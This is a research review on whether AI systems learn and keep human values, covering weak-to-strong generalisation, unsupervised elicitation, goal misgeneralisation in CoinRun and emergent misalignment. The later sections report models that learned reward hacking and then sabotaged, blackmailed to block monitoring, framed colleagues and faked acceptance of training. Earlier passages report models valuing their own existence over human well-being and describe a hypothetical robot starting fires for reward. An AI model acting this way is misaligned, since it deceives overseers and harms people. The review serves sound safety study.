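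Simple networks can beat their supervisors without pretraining, as Oliveira and Paquette's analysis shows. Yao and colleagues acknowledge earlier results of this kind and limit their claim to language models. In the simplified model of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student can also beat its supervisor because the supervisor's training was too restrictive. When that training was tuned as well as possible, a student whose features were poorly suited to the task never beat the supervisor, but one with better features could. The student needs some advantage that suits the task, and for a concept as complicated as consent, it is hard to see where that advantage would come from except the student's training.

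### A proposed test in chess

No published weak-to-strong experiment seems to have used a student trained by self-play. *Trust Functions* (2026) includes strategy games, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) includes tasks in which an agent acts over many steps, but the students in both are language models. Burns and colleagues also used language models as the students in their chess experiments.

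The following proposed experiment, whose results are unknown, would use networks from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains chess programs the way AlphaZero was trained. The project publishes its finished networks and copies saved during training (*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, 2023). According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the project's strongest recent network learned from stored self-play games.

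1. Choose a question with a checkable answer that the network never had to give, such as "Can the player to move win a piece by force within five moves?" A chess engine with plenty of time can supply the correct answers.
2. Use a network that imitates amateur players as the supervisor. Maia-2, a chess network trained on human games, is a candidate, and *Matilda* (2026) uses a similar network for Go that can imitate players of different ranks. The supervisor plays out the next five moves for both sides and answers "yes" if the player to move wins a piece. Its errors should then resemble human oversights.
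3. Train a linear probe on the Leela network with these labels, and another with the correct answers as the strong ceiling. Do the same with a network of equal size and design that has learned only from human games.
4. For both students, calculate PGR and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes they repeat.

Suppose the supervisor scores 70 per cent and both students have a ceiling of 90 per cent. A student trained on human games that reached 82 per cent would have a PGR of 0.6. If the self-taught student reached only 74 per cent, a PGR of 0.2, the difference would suggest that exposure to human play makes elicitation easier, as the worry about leakage implies. If the self-taught student did as well or better while repeating fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, its lack of exposure to human play would look like an advantage. Repeating the test on copies saved during training would show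 whether the improvement appears once the network has learned the relevant concept, as the theory of Yao and colleagues suggests.

Winning a piece matters in every game, so self-play probably teaches a network a lot about it. A harder question would be who wins if a stalemated player, who has no legal move but is not in check, loses instead of drawing. With only a few pieces on the board, a computer can calculate the exact answer. A small network trained on a limited number of these answers could be the supervisor. If the Leela network recovered most of the gap on winning pieces but little of it on the stalemate question, that would suggest weak labels bring out only the distinctions that self-play had made useful. The stalemate question would still be easier than consent, because self-play at least teaches a network to recognise stalemate.

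## What values unsupervised learning produces

The supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments made many mistakes, but they at least gave the student a target. A more hopeful idea is that nobody needs to provide one, because a system that learns to predict enough unlabelled data will pick up human values along the way. This idea combines three claims, that the system will learn what people value, that it will be able to apply this knowledge to new cases, and that it will act on those values. A con man who preys on widows meets the first two conditions but not the third. He knows that people value company and feeling needed, and he can work out what a widow he has just met longs for, but he uses this knowledge to take her savings. Unlabelled data might likewise teach a system what people value and how to judge new cases without making it act on those values.

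### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, like "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and count as indifferent.

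The researchers then looked for a set of utilities, or scores for the outcomes, that would predict these choices:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the model chooses x over y, μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² is how much that utility varies between answers. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the fraction into a probability. If μ(x) = 1, μ(y) = 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

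Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge in a meaningful sense", including some that no developer intended, such as a model valuing its own existence above human well-being.

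But a model can be consistent in one format and inconsistent in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. The answers changed a great deal when the questions were presented differently, and agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict agreement on others. The study didn't test the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues reported, but the questions they used also leave room for interpretation. If one option is only that ten people in Norway survive, the model has to guess what happens to them under the other.

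It is also unclear where the preferences came from. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about a later study, reports that the models in that study had further training after pretraining, as did those in every earlier experiment of this kind its author knew of. Developers usually use human feedback at that stage, so the preferences could reflect people's labels rather than the unlabelled text. Testing what the text alone teaches requires a model that has only been pretrained.

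### Labels without a labeller

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used such models. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label examples without any human labels to learn from. It searches for the set of labelled examples, D, with the highest score:

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − I(D)

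Each xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label, true or false. P is the probability the pretrained model gives that label after reading the other labelled examples. The sum is highest when every label is easy to guess from the rest, a property Wen and colleagues call *mutual predictability*. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and α sets the balance between the sum and this count.

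Their illustration uses four claims. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the other two make the same comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the claims true or false, but only four avoid contradiction. Two of those four mix standards, for example by favouring honesty but cheating on tests, which makes the labels harder to predict from one another. The remaining two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. The formula does not determine which of these is right. The pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the labels favouring honesty and correct code because its training text shows how people use the word "harmless".

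Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it. Wen and colleagues usually started with α = 50. At that value, the score falls by about 29 points when one label's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5, but a contradiction lowers it by only 2. That may be why they found many contradictions when they relied on the score alone. They added a separate step to repair them.

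The table shows the accuracy of models after training on ICM's labels and after training on labels from other sources.

| Question | ICM's labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
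| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |

People judging the blog posts were right only 60 per cent of the time, so their labels would have been unreliable. The last question is the closest to a test of values, and a majority vote of four people determined which answers counted as correct. The model agreed with that majority more often after training on ICM's labels than after training on labels from individual people.

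Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with the company's own standard.

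In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to ETHICS, a public set of moral questions. On questions about everyday morality, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent for a Llama model and from 67 to 96 per cent for a Mistral model. Part of the gain may come from test questions leaking into the pretraining data, but a system trained on enough human text seems to learn much of what people value, and often to apply it correctly.

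*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why such methods work. The most coherent set of answers is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe under the pretrained model's prior, so optimizing for coherence favors simpler hypotheses. The same preference can keep a strong student from copying its supervisor, but it also makes the result depend on which hypotheses are simple under that prior.

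### When something else is more prominent

Wen and colleagues demonstrated this weakness themselves. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the pretrained model doesn't associate good poetry with the sun. A post about *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* notes that the method also cannot handle long inputs, since each prompt has to hold many examples. The later version of the paper includes a variant for long inputs, but searching for coherence still could not reveal a preference that only one person has.

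An unsupervised method can also settle confidently on the wrong feature. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), presents each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe reads the model's internal activity in both cases and gives two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

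[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term penalises a probe that gives both answers a probability of 0.5.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy this formula perfectly. For example, both terms would be zero for a probe that set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others.

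The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The accuracy of probes meant to detect whether a review was positive fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance, and many had instead learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, much as a human simulator would.

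Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses this problem. But labels that follow Alice's opinion are also easy to predict from one another, so it is unclear why the formula would rule them out. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods. They replaced ICM with a procedure of similar accuracy that takes less compute, in which a model's answers become the examples in its next prompt.

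When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points, perhaps because tense is less prominent to the model than someone's opinion. When the researchers asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them mainly by political leaning. Most methods were also about as confident on contested political values as on arithmetic, although only the arithmetic had an agreed answer.

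In another task from the same study, models had to pick out malicious computer commands after seeing examples that were almost all safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. Even labels on a trivial task can apparently be more useful than no labels. A probe trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-weight model, though only 0.67 with a smaller one.

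*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about ICM's results. Putting examples with *random* labels into the prompt closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between using no examples and using correctly labelled ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the model what kind of question it faces. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around 10 points with correct labels, but much less or not at all with the simple unsupervised methods.

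Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46. In the test of common misconceptions, the rule against contradictions required two responses to have the same label exactly when both were true or both were false. The rule therefore used the correct answers, so the 90.9 per cent in the table is not a purely unsupervised result.

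The film-review model still represented whether each review was positive, but other features were more prominent, so these failures don't show that language models lack human values. But someone has to notice when a method finds the wrong feature, and that person may be no better able to judge than an ordinary weak supervisor.

### Ranking an outcome and working for it

Coherent preferences would matter more if models acted on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice test on seven language models, and the utilities they calculated predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. In each prompt, they told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high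 or low.

Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for the promise of a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers told the models to try their hardest, those entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries written without that instruction, so the models could write better and the judges could tell.

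The models may not have believed in the sponsor, though they evidently responded to what the prompt promised in at least some cases. When the sponsor proposed to fund something harmful, such as biological weapons, the entries got worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written when the prompt named no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse entries may have resulted from that training on conduct rather than from a general ranking of outcomes.

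The experiment tests only one way of acting on a preference, which is writing better. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals to help. Still, a model that says it would rather save 1,000 lives may not put more effort into an essay to save them.

### Changing conduct by changing the text

Pretraining can influence behaviour more directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that were trained on different text about AI. For one model, they removed most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This affected about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept that text and added invented articles, stories and lectures, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data.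 The added text for one of these models described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the added text for the other described systems that behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any later training. The researchers added texts about situations like those in the first group of questions, but none about situations like those in the second.

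| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations like those in the added texts | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45 per cent is not a strong tendency in either direction. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones or removing text. The effect carried over to situations that the added texts did not cover, so the model probably had not only memorised the right choices.

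All four models then received the same further training, on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model previously trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unchanged text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the unchanged-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct later.

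Adding good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the original training gave most of the benefit. After further training, a model given the examples only at that stage chose the bad action in 15.2 per cent of cases, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on them throughout. Good examples did not prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on unsafe material. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining from different starting points, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

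Choosing an action on a questionnaire is easier than carrying it out. Tice and colleagues say that their test measures "propensities rather than execution", because their models were too weak for realistic tasks. But the result makes sense because a language model acts by writing the text it predicts, whereas a con man can predict what an honest person would do without doing it. A model trained on many texts about AI assistants that accept being switched off is therefore more likely to write that it accepts being switched off.

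### What remains without human text

A system that has never read human text can't learn from stories about well-behaved AI. ICM could not use such a system to label examples, because the system wouldn't know what "harmless" means. All the experiments above used language models, so the case that a system can learn values from other data has to rest on argument.

A network trained to predict the next frame of a video or the next state of a simulation learns to rank outcomes only by how likely they are. If dark clouds gather over a wedding, a good network will give rain a high probability, whether or not anyone wants it. The usual training loss, −log P(what happened next), has no term for whether the outcome was good. A simulation of colliding balls or flowing water contains nothing that has preferences, so the network can't learn any from it.

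Chess positions are more informative about the players' goals if they come from real games. Suppose a network learns to predict the moves in millions of games that AlphaZero played against itself, with the results deleted. It will learn that both players protect their own king and attack the other's, and from this it could infer what they are trying to achieve. The preferences are in the players' choices, not in the rules for moving the pieces, so if the players had instead learned to get themselves checkmated, the same training would teach the network that opposite goal.

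Video could reveal preferences in the same way, and on a far larger scale. Gazelles run from lions, parents pull children away from traffic, and people leave smoky buildings. Even footage of an empty street shows some of what people want, since somebody wanted the locks on the doors and the handrails on the steps. Footage of people is a borderline case of non-human data, because it records human behavior, even if the people aren't acting for the system's benefit. Injury, hunger and the loss of offspring matter to so many creatures that a general concept of what creatures avoid might be a very efficient way to predict their behavior.

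But video shows what people do more clearly than what they think they should do. A man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day appears to value smoking, though he may have been trying to quit for years. If he writes about it, a language model can learn that he wishes he didn't smoke, whereas a video model might have to infer this from evidence such as a half-full packet in the bin.

A network can also represent a preference without sharing it. To predict a chase, it needs to represent what both the lion and the gazelle want, but that gives it no reason to adopt either animal's goal.

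Language models learn to predict both honest people and con men, yet developers can get them to behave like the honest ones. Similarly, a robot that learned from video could predict what a kind person would do next, and then do it. Its conduct would reflect that person's preferences even if nobody had explained them. But a robot that only imitates people would find it hard to do what no person can. To go well beyond them, it would probably need reinforcement learning, and then it could come to use its knowledge of what people want merely to obtain reward. Byrnes expects the advantage from imitation to be lost in this way.

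Suppose developers reward a robot for getting people out of burning buildings. The robot would need to know that people fear fire, where they will run and whom they will try to save. That knowledge would be equally useful whether the robot's goal became keeping people safe or collecting the reward, which it could also do by starting fires when nobody was watching.

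## Whether goals learned in training carry over to new situations

Suppose developers train a rescue robot in fire drills where the dummies are always on the top floor, and reward it for every dummy it brings out. The robot learns to climb burning stairs and force doors open. When a real fire traps people in the basement, the robot climbs to the top floor, searches it expertly and rescues nobody. Its skills carried over, but the goal it had learned was to search the top floor. The fourth premise of the hope is that a system will pursue the goal its developers meant to teach it, even where nobody can check.

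*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new situation but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. This differs from a loss of skill, in which a robot trained in smoke drills would walk into walls when it met thicker smoke. Goal misgeneralisation is more dangerous than a loss of skill, which only causes accidents, because a capable robot can use all its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

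Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a wrongly specified reward. If developers rewarded the robot each time it carried a person through the door, it could score very well by carrying the same person in and out all day. The robot on the top floor scores nothing, even though its reward is correct. So a supervisor who makes no mistakes in training can still end up with a system that has the wrong goal.

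Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill by comparing two explanations of a route τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of the route if the system is steering towards some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the system only reacts to whatever is in front of it. A system has misgeneralised if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ). The researchers tested this on routes they constructed in a simple grid, using negative logarithms, so lower values mean higher probability. For routes that led straight to the goal's old location, −log p_agt was 14.1 and −log p_dev was 30, which made steering by far the better explanation. For routes that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, which made reacting slightly the better explanation. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex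 environments, so researchers usually have to judge from what an agent does.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using only the picture on the screen. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

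The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. In training, running to the right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either goal. Running to the right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid obstacles, and they show it jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat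 less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted their agent slightly.

"Run to the right" is also only a guess at what the agent had learned, since it might have been aiming for the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to that value. Inferring the agent's goal from these predictions would therefore have given the wrong answer.

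In CoinRun, randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agent much better at going for the coin, and randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to pursue them anywhere. A similar experiment by Langosco and colleagues, with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, needed more variety. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

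The 100,000 different layouts did not help, because none of them separated the coin from the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses α for the share of training levels in which the true goal and its substitute require different behavior, and β for the same share after deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. To raise α, a supervisor has to anticipate the substitute and know the right outcome when the two goals conflict, which is easy when the goal is to reach a coin but much harder when it involves consent.

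The system might instead find the conflict itself. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. The agent produced two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for, and showed a person one picture for each. After the person chose one picture and the agent trained further, it got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The researchers' company keeps the method proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it. If the method works, a weak supervisor who can tell what the two pictures show could correct a goal with one bit of information.

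Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where an agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, and a more capable system could come to pursue money or computing power in the same way.

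### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned too narrow a lesson from its training, language models sometimes learn one that is far too broad. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They *finetuned* a well-behaved model (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Afterwards, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, a behaviour they called *emergent misalignment*. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

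As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone could not have caused it. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

Nadaf could not reproduce this contrast in the answers of a smaller model with 14 billion weights. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no innocent explanation, but 375 steps later this difference did not appear in its answers. The control is therefore weaker evidence for small models than for the models in which Betley and colleagues first saw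 the effect.

Training a model to write insecure code is artificial, since no developer wants to do it, but developers do accidentally teach models to cheat. In *reward hacking*, a model obtains its reward without doing the task, for example by getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. A flawed reward causes the cheating, but the model may learn other things from being rewarded for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of this by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for real products. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious goals, carried out acts resembling sabotage, and pretended to accept their training while keeping other aims.

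Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. As in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the prompt hinted at ways to cheat, so neither experiment shows how often a model would find such tricks unaided. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as when they could use blackmail to stop their company from installing a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

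Telling models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*, prevented most of this. These models cheated just as the others did, but afterwards they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies they tried. A second outside replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit, so its effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

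Inoculation prompting may also hide some of the problem. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which tested the technique on models trained to imitate examples, not on reinforcement learning, suggests that a model may learn to show the unwanted trait only when something in the prompt triggers it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a later finding that harmless prompts resembling the training instruction can still bring out misaligned answers, even when a model shows no misalignment on standard tests. The fourth premise would then fail, and a supervisor relying on standard tests would miss the failure.

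### Characters from human text

The leading explanation for these broad effects, set out by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, is that language models learn characters. To predict text written by and about all sorts of people, a network has to learn to simulate them, including doctors, internet trolls and the villains of novels. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. Each new training example is evidence about who this assistant is, and makes the model more like the sort of character who would give the answer in that example.

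A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could work. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. A conscientious programmer puts an unrequested security hole in one program in 100, and a malicious programmer does so in half. Each insecure example is then 50 times as likely to come from the malicious programmer, and two of them shift the odds to 2,500 to 99, or about 25 to 1, that the assistant is malicious. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both programmers would write it, so the odds don't change. Actual finetuning doesn't follow probability theory this neatly, and Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of the idea somewhat too strong.

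They cite cases that don't involve villainy. For example, a model finetuned to use archaic bird names also gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late 1870s and the 1880s. The only connection between the two is that the same kind of person would say both.

Studies of the networks' internal activity also provide evidence. Marks and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenAI's GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity that controls emergent misalignment and also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model could cause as many as 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting such patterns in a misaligned model brought it nearly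 back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training. He had a model read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a cautious speaker, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He then finetuned the model on bad advice while removing those differences from its activity throughout. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none, but removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless pattern to the model without finetuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

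This support is weaker than it looks, because removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, which makes it less surprising that nothing spread. The model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the pattern could have come from human text or from that later training.

Jose and Stastny tested how easily new text can change what a model associates with a character trait. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their systems. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged in a debate. But after reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Its stated opinion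 of cheating was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions worked as intended, and models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. Text could apparently add a new association but not undo the old one between cheating and bad character.

Character selection may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that bad finetuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart and play them consistently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the explanation doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model can also have goals that belong to none of its characters.

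### An agent with no characters to choose from

If the explanation is right, the broad generalisation of both good and bad behaviour depends on human text. People who write about fraud, cruelty and sabotage often attribute them to the same sort of person, and a language model learns this association. A weak supervisor who rewards honesty in a few hundred cases they can check might therefore select an honest character that also behaves well in cases they can't check. The effect of adding stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining is consistent with this explanation.

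An agent trained only on mazes or simulated bodies has not learned about good and bad characters from text. Marks and colleagues note that when networks learn board games from random weights, any goals they develop cannot come from characters in text. An agent like this probably wouldn't start praising dictators after learning to cheat on a test. But teaching it not to steal kidneys also wouldn't give it a reason to stop stealing money, unless it already represented something the two had in common. Its supervisor would have to separate the right goal from each plausible substitute, as the researchers did with the coin.

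No experiment seems to have tested this directly. CoinRun agents differ from language models in size, task and training method, as well as in not being trained on text, so any of these could explain the contrast. A self-taught system might also learn about types of character without text. If it spent years trading with many kinds of partners, it could learn that those who cheat on weight tend to cheat on quality too, and its own conduct might then generalise in the same way.

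The way a self-taught agent generalises may also be less chaotic than one would expect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain shape and colour in small mazes, such as a red cross. Twelve had one goal, and the other 96 had a first goal and then a second. The researchers then offered every agent all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, many of them new, and recorded which object it reached first. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

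P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

An object that scores one point more than another should be chosen over it about 73 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in the agents' choices, and a goal from the first stage still influenced an agent after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history, including for kinds of training their method hadn't been fitted to.

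"Less predictable" may mean only that people can't guess the result from their own experience. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal's colour, 89 per cent of the time, whereas most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. Anyone relying on intuition would have been wrong about one of the two experiments. Brown and Young could work out the regularities because they had trained many small agents in different ways, which isn't feasible with a superintelligent one.

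Any plan that adds human guidance at the end of training must account for goals that persist from earlier training. If an agent has already learned to value whatever usually accompanies its reward, a weak supervisor's labels may strengthen that goal wherever it fits them, and the intended goal may hardly form.

### Whether long training wears the character away

A system that starts from human text and then learns by trial and error begins with a character learned from that text. The character may not last, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and acting in character isn't always the best way to get them. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in later training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. They think this is most plausible in settings far from human experience, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors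 or genomes, or running equipment in hundreds of factories. These are largely the same settings in which a system would learn from non-human data.

As of February 2026, Marks and colleagues had the impression that the character explanation had not become a worse guide to how AI assistants behave, although developers had greatly increased later training during 2025. They did not measure this. They cite a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of the internal features examined were specific to the model after its later training. Evidence on whether such training teaches new abilities is mixed. In one study they mention, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

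Other results bear on the question less directly. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured how far finetuning moved models towards traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness. The change became pronounced only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and it nearly disappeared when training penalised the model for departing from its original answers. Developers could use the same kind of penalty to protect a good character, though it would also limit how much the system can learn. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding but drifted from it in those about therapy or philosophy. This drift happened within single conversations, so it doesn't show that training had eroded the character.

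Evidence is mixed on whether early lessons survive later training. Tice and colleagues put good examples into pretraining, and the benefit survived later training, but that training included no long period of reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of a similar intervention often disappeared after further training and didn't extend to more realistic tests. Early goals persisted in Brown and Young's mazes, but the second stage of training was only as long as the first. Training with AlphaProof's proportions of human and self-generated material would be a much harder test of whether a character learned early persists.

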